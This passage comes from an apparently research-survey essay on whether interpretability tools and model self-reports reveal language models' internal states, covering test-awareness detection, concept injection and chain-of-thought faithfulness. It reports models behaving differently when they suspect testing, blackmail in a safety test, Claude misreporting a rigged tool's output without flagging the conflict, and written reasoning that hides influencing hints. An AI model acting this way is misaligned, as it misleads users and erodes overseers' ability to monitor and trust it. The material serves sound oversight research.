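Li and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model. Its own weights may have contained information about the Oxford study, which it then produced whenever an activation suggested chocolate. This might not matter to an auditor, since the information would still have come from the altered model's training. But it means the successful audits don't prove that the motive was present in the activations the verbalizer described.

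The difference between layers is some evidence that the motive in the explanation came from the model's activations rather than from the verbalizer's prior knowledge. The later layer's verbalizer never mentioned the motive, although it presumably started with the same knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues had also found features for reward-model bias only in earlier layers.

A description of a model's internal state can be useful even if nobody trusts it at first. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to guess that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers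 left in the original language. The guess could have been wrong, but they found such examples in the data.

### Suspicion of being tested

No such record exists for whether a model suspects that it is being tested. To estimate this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grading model then checked the descriptions for signs of suspicion and flagged the whole transcript if even one description contained them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time. This shows that the grading model usually classified the descriptions as they did, but not that the descriptions were true.

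Requiring only one description in 50 makes the measure very sensitive. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one in a thousand descriptions, and its errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged. At an error rate of one in a hundred, about 40% would be. The percentages therefore don't measure how confident the model was.

The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% rate as a rough noise level. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

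They then tried to change the model's suspicion to see whether the measure changed with it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic never raised the measure, although several of the decreases were small enough to be chance. One rewrite turned an exam question about an unknown compound into a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The researchers also steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a similar one that didn't. Adding this vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered the measure on all six.

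Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But a state that merely tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. One description counted as a sign of suspicion was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize the style of a familiar set of programming problems without concluding that anyone was testing it.

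The steering result doesn't settle this either. The researchers added a vector related to testing to the activations that the verbalizer read, and the descriptions then mentioned testing more often. That would happen whether the vector represented a belief about the present situation or just the topic of testing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model asked directly about its internal state might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer would be more honest, because its reward depends on conveying everything in the activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a description could convey everything needed to identify the activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

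A low count isn't reassuring, either. On the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that some fine-tuned oracles couldn't name a particular concept that a linear probe could still find inside the oracle itself. The oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers.

Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for claims that nobody can check. This is a sensible warning, but the rate for uncheckable claims could also be lower. For example, a claim that the model suspects it is being tested is closer to a theme than to a detail, and verbalizers are more accurate about themes than details.

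The best evidence about the role of such a state comes from changing it and watching what the model does. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail after researchers suppressed its suspicion. That experiment used a different model and a different tool. Even that result doesn't show whether the model thought the scenario was a test or just fiction, since either belief would explain why it behaved worse without the suspicion.

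## Whether models can report their own internal states

An auditor can also ask a model whether it suspects it is being tested, which requires no verbalizer or access to activations. But a fluent answer may only imitate human self-descriptions in the training data, as Gemini's account of writing its elephant poem seems to have done. To tell a real report from an imitation, researchers need a definition of introspection and an internal state whose content they already know.

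### What counts as introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness, the first three of which are described here. First, the model's description of its state must be accurate. Second, the description must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it the phrase, the description is accurate but not grounded. Third, the state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. A model that works out from its own strange replies that someone has tampered with it fails this condition.

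The fourth condition is metacognitive representation, which means that the model internally represents the fact that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with "love" only because of the stimulation. The answer would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would not have represented the thought before it said the word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments offer only indirect evidence for this condition.

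Comșa and Shanahan require only that an introspective report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. They follow philosophical accounts on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. On such an account, a model that infers a low sampling temperature from its own transcript is introspecting in one of the ways people do.

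Critics object that this definition leaves out privileged access, the advantage people have over others in knowing their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without watching yourself, while others have to go by your expression or your words. In a 2025 paper that Lindsey quotes, Siyuan Song and three co-authors therefore count a process as introspective only if it is more reliable than any method that takes no more computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. The same group re-examined the temperature example and found that a model's estimate followed the style of its text rather than the actual setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models also predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'.

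How to define "introspection" is partly a matter of taste. But privileged access is what makes a self-report useful to an auditor, because the auditor doesn't need to ask the model about anything an outsider could infer from the transcript.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because everything a model does depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as negative is reading out a hidden state, and nobody calls that introspection. Like Lindsey, they require a representation that is about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. Its reports could be highly accurate, although the rule would not represent the vector as one of its own states. Accuracy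 alone can't distinguish this rule from real self-monitoring, so researchers also have to look at how the model produces the report.

### Injecting a known concept

In concept injection, researchers create the internal state themselves, so they know what it is. Lindsey obtained vectors for concepts such as "bread" from Claude's activations on "Tell me about" prompts, as the J-space researchers did. In a different prompt, Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

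On injection trials, the program scaled the concept's vector to a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at one layer, at every position from just before the question to the end of the reply. It added nothing on control trials.

The prompt is identical in trials with and without an injection, so someone who sees only the text can't tell them apart before the reply begins. If the first words of the reply depend on whether there was an injection, the difference must come from the activations. A judge model counted a trial as a success only if the reply reported an injection before it mentioned the concept, because after that the model could have learned of the injection by reading its own reply. This may have happened in one failed trial, where the model denied any injection, used the word "amphitheaters" in describing its mental state, remarked that this was odd, and changed its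 answer.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It and Opus 4 did best of the nine released Claude models, and the other models' rates did not closely follow their general ability. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 control trials. Some unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. Models that had been through only the first stage of training also raised many false alarms and did no better than chance.

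To test whether the vectors just push the model towards "yes", Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also claim to detect a concept just so it could talk about it, but it still succeeded on 18% of trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

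Much of the effect depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. An auditor looking for an unknown state usually could not tell the model what to look for. Most of the descriptive detail in successful replies, such as a thought that felt like a light coming on in a dark room, also cannot be checked.

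In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and the researchers forced it to respond with an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. If they had injected the "bread" vector while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the forced word had no such effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. The effect was strongest for injections just past the model's midpoint, whereas the model detected injections best about two-thirds of the way through, so the two probably use different mechanisms.

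### Noticing a disturbance and naming it

The question about injected thoughts tests both whether a model notices the injection and whether it can name the concept. Naming the concept is less surprising, since adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) separated the two abilities by repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

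Both models often reported an injection and then named the wrong concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had partial access to the content.

In a second test, the researchers put the injected concept into the conversation, making the model appear to have said "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." This clue raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the stray word never led either model to report an injection. The models also named the concept much less often if the injection stopped before the reply began. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that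 something is unusual and then identify the concept by other means. They compare this to an account of human introspection in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up an explanation.

Some of their controls also cast doubt on the detections. At one setting with a high detection rate, Qwen agreed on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection when the question was about a different model. A raw detection rate can therefore partly reflect a tendency to say "yes" to this kind of question.

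There is some evidence that a model's reports can carry information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, ended the injection, and then asked the model to identify the concept. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept, or 1.05 bits when the prompt included the document on introspection. Perfect identification would carry 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment doesn't clearly separate recognizing a concept from merely being more likely to say it.

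*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept and how it names that concept, and found largely separate mechanisms. For detection, some features shortly after the injection layer respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming relies mostly on later layers.

The same study tested whether detection was only a push towards "yes" along a single direction $w$. If so, the model would report an injected vector $v$ whenever

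$$w \cdot v > \tau$$

for some positive threshold $\tau$. For two concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A point in opposite directions, so at most one of them could pass the threshold. Yet for 23.3% of random pairs of easily detected concepts, both led to a detection. A single direction did explain part of the effect. When the researchers swapped each detected concept's component along the most relevant direction for that of an undetected concept, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%.

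Training strongly affects what a model reports. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has published checkpoints from each stage of training, the early versions claimed to detect injections whether or not there were any. False alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide a model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as a form of refusal.

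| Model | Reported an injection | Reported and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The first three rows give each model's best result, and Qwen's two figures come from different layers. The Gemma rows use one layer and a fairly weak injection. The studies also used different judges and injection strengths, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

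### What the input can explain

Some tests of introspection vary the input. Ji-An and colleagues have a model read short descriptions of people's actions, some of them unethical. They measure how far the model's activations lie along some direction and label each description "high" or "low" accordingly. They then show the model labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Because the labels come from the model's activations, a model that labels the new descriptions correctly appears to be introspecting.

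Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the token embeddings, before any layer of the model had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions, so the words alone were enough to solve the task. When the researchers built a direction from randomly shuffled labels, so that it tracked nothing meaningful about the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

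They found the same problem in a study of whether models can tell how strongly they "believe" a remembered fact or a false claim in the prompt. The models chose the right one of three labels 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 48% to 57% of the time. Success on these tasks is not evidence that the models have access to their internal states, though neither result shows that they lack it.

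Concept injection avoids this problem because the text never changes. But Singh and colleagues object that every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only that state will appear to detect the injection itself. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt repeatedly tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi.

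When it could answer only "injected" or "not injected", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of real injection trials, 48.5% of gaslight trials and no ordinary trials. In another version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B could also attribute a disturbance to the prompt. With one wording, it attributed 40.2% of real injections to an injection and 37.6% to the prompt, so when it reported a disturbance on these trials, it was about equally likely to choose either cause. It attributed only 17.3% of gaslight trials to an injection. This might suggest some sensitivity to the cause, but the injections may simply have disturbed it more, since it classed 55% of gaslight trials as ordinary.

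Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting anomalies can be a form of introspection. They count noticing a change inside the model as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't run through the model's text and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect what a state contains without detecting where it came from. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which claims a detection justifies. The report "Something in my processing is unusual" may be true and rest on privileged access, but these models don't seem able to tell that "someone has injected a thought".

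### Locating the disturbance

Asking a model where a disturbance occurred avoids the problem of a tendency to say "yes", because the model has to choose among several places. Zou and colleagues gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected token or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so it couldn't depend on anything the model had already written in its reply.

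Averaged over six kinds of label, Gemma 3 12B named the right token on 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B on 54% and Llama 3.1 8B on 44%. Guessing among the ten tokens would give 10%. With no injection, the models correctly answered "none" 88%, 89% and 63% of the time, respectively. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary test.

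The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens a model reads. In each model, groups of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether it reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position it reported. Redirecting the router heads' attention to a different token usually changed the answer to that token's label. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore hold the information needed to answer a question but fail to report it because a separate mechanism blocks the answer.

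Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model reports with what its activations contain. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and altered its activations throughout one of them, using a vector four times as long as a typical activation. They then asked the model to identify that sentence. On the same trials, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the sentence from the activation at the position where the model would answer.

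| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the location could be decoded almost perfectly from the model's activations, but the model's answers were at chance. Later the model learned to report the location. The base model could do this without preference training. This is consistent with the OLMo result on detection, because here the model only had to choose a sentence, not decide whether anything had happened.

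In a network with random weights, the same probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the information was present even before training. Attention carries traces of a large disturbance to later tokens whatever the weights are. Reporting a location may therefore require little more than detecting an obvious trace, and Rubin and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that a model could explain its reasoning.

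The gap between probe and answer also depends on how the test is set up. When the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They chose the main setting because the released model performed best there, so 89.6% is close to the best result they found.

### States that a probe can read and a report omits

In other studies, the models' reports never matched the probe's accuracy. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, Ferrara altered part of its computation, such as an attention head or a vector in the residual stream, then asked the model whether anything had changed and, in some tests, what or where.

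The design has three controls. In sham runs the program alters nothing, which exposes a model that always answers "yes". Random disturbances, ideally matched for how much they disrupt the output, show whether the model detects only general disruption. Ferrara achieved this matching for only one of the eight models. A copy of the model that receives only the visible text shows how much an outsider could infer.

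Ferrara tested whether models could report changes to their internal states, and no model did better than chance over more than 78,000 measurements. Ferrara measured the probability that an altered run would get a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models got 0.5007. Yet in the two models Ferrara examined most closely, a linear probe recognized altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes made no errors on 200 new trials.

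Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every run, but it expressed less confidence on altered runs. This difference separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647. As with numerical ratings of mood, the graded answer contained information that the yes-or-no answer did not.

A probe learns what to look for from labelled examples, while the model gets no such training. A signal that a probe can read might also have no effect on the model's behaviour, and the model's failure to report it would then matter less. Ferrara's second study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), used a state that clearly did affect behaviour. Earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. The experiment doesn't address whether a model feels anything when this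 direction is active.

Ferrara added the pain direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its response. In a new turn, the model had to say whether it had undergone pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. In some trials, Ferrara kept the direction applied to the earlier tokens while the model answered. In others, the model answered after the same text without the direction, which shows how much it could infer from its altered words alone.

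The models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters named pain in only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In that combination, 4 of 120 reports named pain, but 3 of the same 120 also did so from the text alone. In all 17,640 of its reports, Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed. It gave this answer whether pain, sadness, fear or nothing had been injected, so its reports carried no information about which of these had occurred.

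A linear probe could nevertheless read the state from the activation just before the report, distinguishing pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the text differed. The state also changed what the model did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

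The model may no longer have been able to detect the state because the injection was absent from its answer. Ferrara therefore kept the direction active throughout the question and the report. At about the dose that had changed behaviour in the earlier work, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher dose, Llama 3.1 8B named it in 37.8%. But it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the injection was affecting its judgements about emotion in general.

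"Pain" may also have been the wrong word for the state. Under this direction, Llama's completions of "I feel" contained words such as "guilty" and "stupid", but never words for physical pain. A model in this state might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list, but that can't explain why most models answered that nothing had changed. Unsteered copies of the models recognized pain in 15% to 79% of the strongly altered responses when reading them as someone else's writing. By the definition that Song and co-authors prefer, these self-reports did worse than an outsider would have.

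Ferrara trained the missing connection between a model's internal states and its reports with a small addition to the model's weights. After training on 80 tasks, the model reported the condition correctly on all 40 new tasks, although the text was the same in every condition. But the trained models correctly named at most 6% of injected directions that had not been part of the training. Such training seems to teach a model to recognize particular states, so an auditor would have to know in advance which states to train for.

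The failures come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the best concept injection results come from larger ones. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Zou and colleagues' small models could locate a disturbance and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model became far more sensitive after reading a document. The Claude models that Lindsey tested date from 2025 or earlier. These results are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

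### Predicting oneself and predicting a near-twin

Injections are artificial, so some researchers look for privileged access in ordinary behaviour. A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about how they would respond to a given prompt, such as what the second character of their response would be. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on the same facts about the first.

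Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model's advantage in predicting itself could come from similarity. Someone with your upbringing and tastes might predict your choices better than a stranger could, without any access to your thoughts. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it should predict itself best even if it only answers from its own general knowledge. A fair comparison requires a second model that is very similar to the first, such as one with the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

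They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log-probabilities it gives the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They also asked each model which sentence was better, and calculated its stated preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A has privileged access, its stated preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a near-twin B, after allowing for how similar A and B are.

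The study found no sign that models have privileged access to their own probabilities. The more alike two models were, the better one's statements predicted the other's probabilities, and a model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than this similarity would suggest. The models could handle the questions, since both their answers and their probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence. But the two agreed only weakly on individual pairs of sentences. A second experiment, on predicting words, had the same result. The models all date from 2024 and had no special training in self-prediction, so the study doesn't rule out that training could produce the ability.

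Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned concepts, but would call it self-modelling rather than introspection because it doesn't require the model to be aware of its processing. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about Binder's result. A model could work out internally what its response would be and then read off the second character. This would use information that an outsider lacks, but nothing in the process would represent the model's own state as a state.

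Models also learn to describe their own activations better than other models do. One explanation for this apparent advantage is architectural: a model's later layers already work with vectors in its own format, while a different model first has to learn to translate them. The advantage is a good reason to build a verbalizer from a copy of the model it will read, as natural language autoencoders do, but it doesn't show that the model monitors itself.

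A study by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result, avoids the comparison between models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or refrigerators. Each person's choices depended on five attributes with random weights, which never appeared in the training text. In fresh conversations, the models' statements about these weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that governed their choices. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the answers didn't come from common sense. Further training in accurate self-report raised the correlations to about 0.75 on new kinds of choice.

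The models couldn't have read these numbers from the conversation, which makes this good evidence of privileged access. But fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "price matters a lot to this person" alongside the tendency to choose cheaper options, and the model could then repeat that fact without using the process that makes the choice. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing for this by looking for computation that the decision and the self-report share, without relying on what the report says. If they share none, even an accurate report gives little reason to expect accuracy when the decision process changes.

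## Explaining a computation: stated reasons and the actual process

When a language model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, the process consists of many internal states, such as an activation that represents Texas, and the causal links between them. A report can describe every state correctly and still be wrong about the process, because a state can be active without affecting the answer.

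Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 479 changes to prompts that each altered some odd behaviour of Gemma-3-27B, and had a natural language autoencoder describe the model's activations on the original prompts. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only three of the 479 cases. Because such descriptions rarely cover causal links, people who want to find out how a model reached an answer usually ask the model or read its written reasoning.

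### How people explain their choices

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

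Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead explain them using shared ideas about what makes someone like a product or a person. They found that outsiders who read only a description of a situation tended to give the same reasons as the participants. Such an explanation can be true if the shared idea happens to be right, but an outsider could have given it too.

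In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment on what they later called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any, so his reason must have come from the photograph in his hand. The researchers found few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave on ordinary trials, though this doesn't prove that people invent their reasons on ordinary trials too.

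Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report information they are currently attending to. For example, someone who multiplies 24 by 36 while thinking aloud can state each intermediate product as they compute it. Reports become unreliable when researchers ask about something people never attended to, such as the position of the stockings, or ask so late that people have to reconstruct their thoughts. On this view, people who are asked why they did something often have to guess.

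Singh and colleagues cite a related finding that people can judge how well they have memorized something by its familiarity, without any access to the memory itself.

A model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, although it can change the process it describes. An explanation the model gives afterwards resembles the shoppers' answers, and the model can draw on many shared ideas from its training data.

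### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing any steps. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the total by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, effectively applying a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

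When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer. It also overlaps with the traced computation, since both combine the 6 with the 9. But the model described a sequence of steps, while the tracing showed two parallel paths and nothing that corresponded to carrying a 1.

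The likely reason is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of predicting the answer. Writing the explanation is also a separate computation, and the model may well have used the school method for it.

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that Lindsey and colleagues computed their graphs on a substitute model, trained to imitate the original using parts that are easier to interpret. A substitute can produce the same outputs as the original through a different process. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by altering a feature and checking whether the original model's output changes as predicted, but the features still come from the substitute.

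### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

The other case comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, the user couldn't see the tool's output, but the model was to report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

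The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that stored answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both affected the final answer, but the earlier result had more influence.

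The model's answer was correct arithmetic, but a user who had asked for the tool's result would naturally assume the number came from the tool. It is less clear whether the model intended to mislead the user. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. The graph shows where the answer came from, but it doesn't test that interpretation.

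The cause was also easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without the explanation, and asked for the five most likely causes. In all 20 attempts, the first guess matched the autoencoder's explanation. The graph was therefore mainly useful for confirming a guess that an outsider could have made.

### Hints that written reasoning leaves out

Attribution graphs take a lot of work, so most research on stated reasons uses a simpler hint test, much like the one Denamganaï used on verbalizers. If adding a hint changes a model's answer, a faithful account of that answer should mention the hint.

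*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts the best-known early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the answer options in their example questions so that the correct one always came first. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, but their reasoning never mentioned it. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering would acknowledge a hint in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

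The 2026 figures for openly released models are mostly higher, but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 such models, which acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. The overall rate was 69.7% according to one automated judge and 82.6% according to another. For hints that consisted of the user's opinion, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models was more stable than the percentages.

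Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether one reads its reasoning or its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers they give the user. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse almost never happened. Several companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the summary can also leave out the hint.

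Karvonen and colleagues found similar failures in ordinary requests, without artificial planted hints. One user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 of its responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random. The show's popularity therefore seems to have contributed little. Like the shoppers, the model gave a sensible reason for a choice that position had affected.

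*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful on tasks the model can't do without it, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) relates the model's need for written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. It tests whether the reasoning matters by inserting errors into it and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. If the model still reaches the same answer, the answer did not depend on that part of the reasoning.

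### Losses and inventions

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Many parts of a model work at once, so any account that describes their work in a sequence of sentences has to omit something. They found that in some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were allowed to write more.

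The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. If an account leaves out a cause, a longer account or a better question may bring it out. If the model would have told the same story whatever the cause, more detail only makes the story more convincing. Mutual information, which measures how much a report reveals about a state, can also express this difference. Let $C$ be the actual cause of an answer and $E$ the explanation. An explanation that is merely incomplete satisfies

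$$0 < I(C;E) < H(C),$$

whereas $I(C;E) = 0$ if the model is equally likely to give each explanation whatever the cause. Such an explanation can still be true. A model that always explained its additions by the school method would be right whenever it happened to use that method, but a reader could never learn from the explanation which method it had used.

The reply about 491 loses information because the model left out the tool's result and the fact that it conflicted with the model's own. Information is also lost when the written reasoning helps produce the answer but never mentions a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes another case, in which a model writes a wrong step and then continues as though it had corrected the mistake, without mentioning the correction.

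The carried 1 and the popularity of *Phineas and Ferb* both look like reasons the model invented. People would find either reason natural, but the evidence points to a different cause in each case. A single example can't prove that an explanation is unconnected to the process, though. To establish that, researchers have to vary the cause many times and check whether the explanation changes with it.

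### Training written reasoning to admit influences

The same comparison can provide training data. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) introduces a method in which a model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts how the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the influence of the cue explicit. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

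Hase and Potts tried this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using problems that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, the second model caught 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. Afterwards it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

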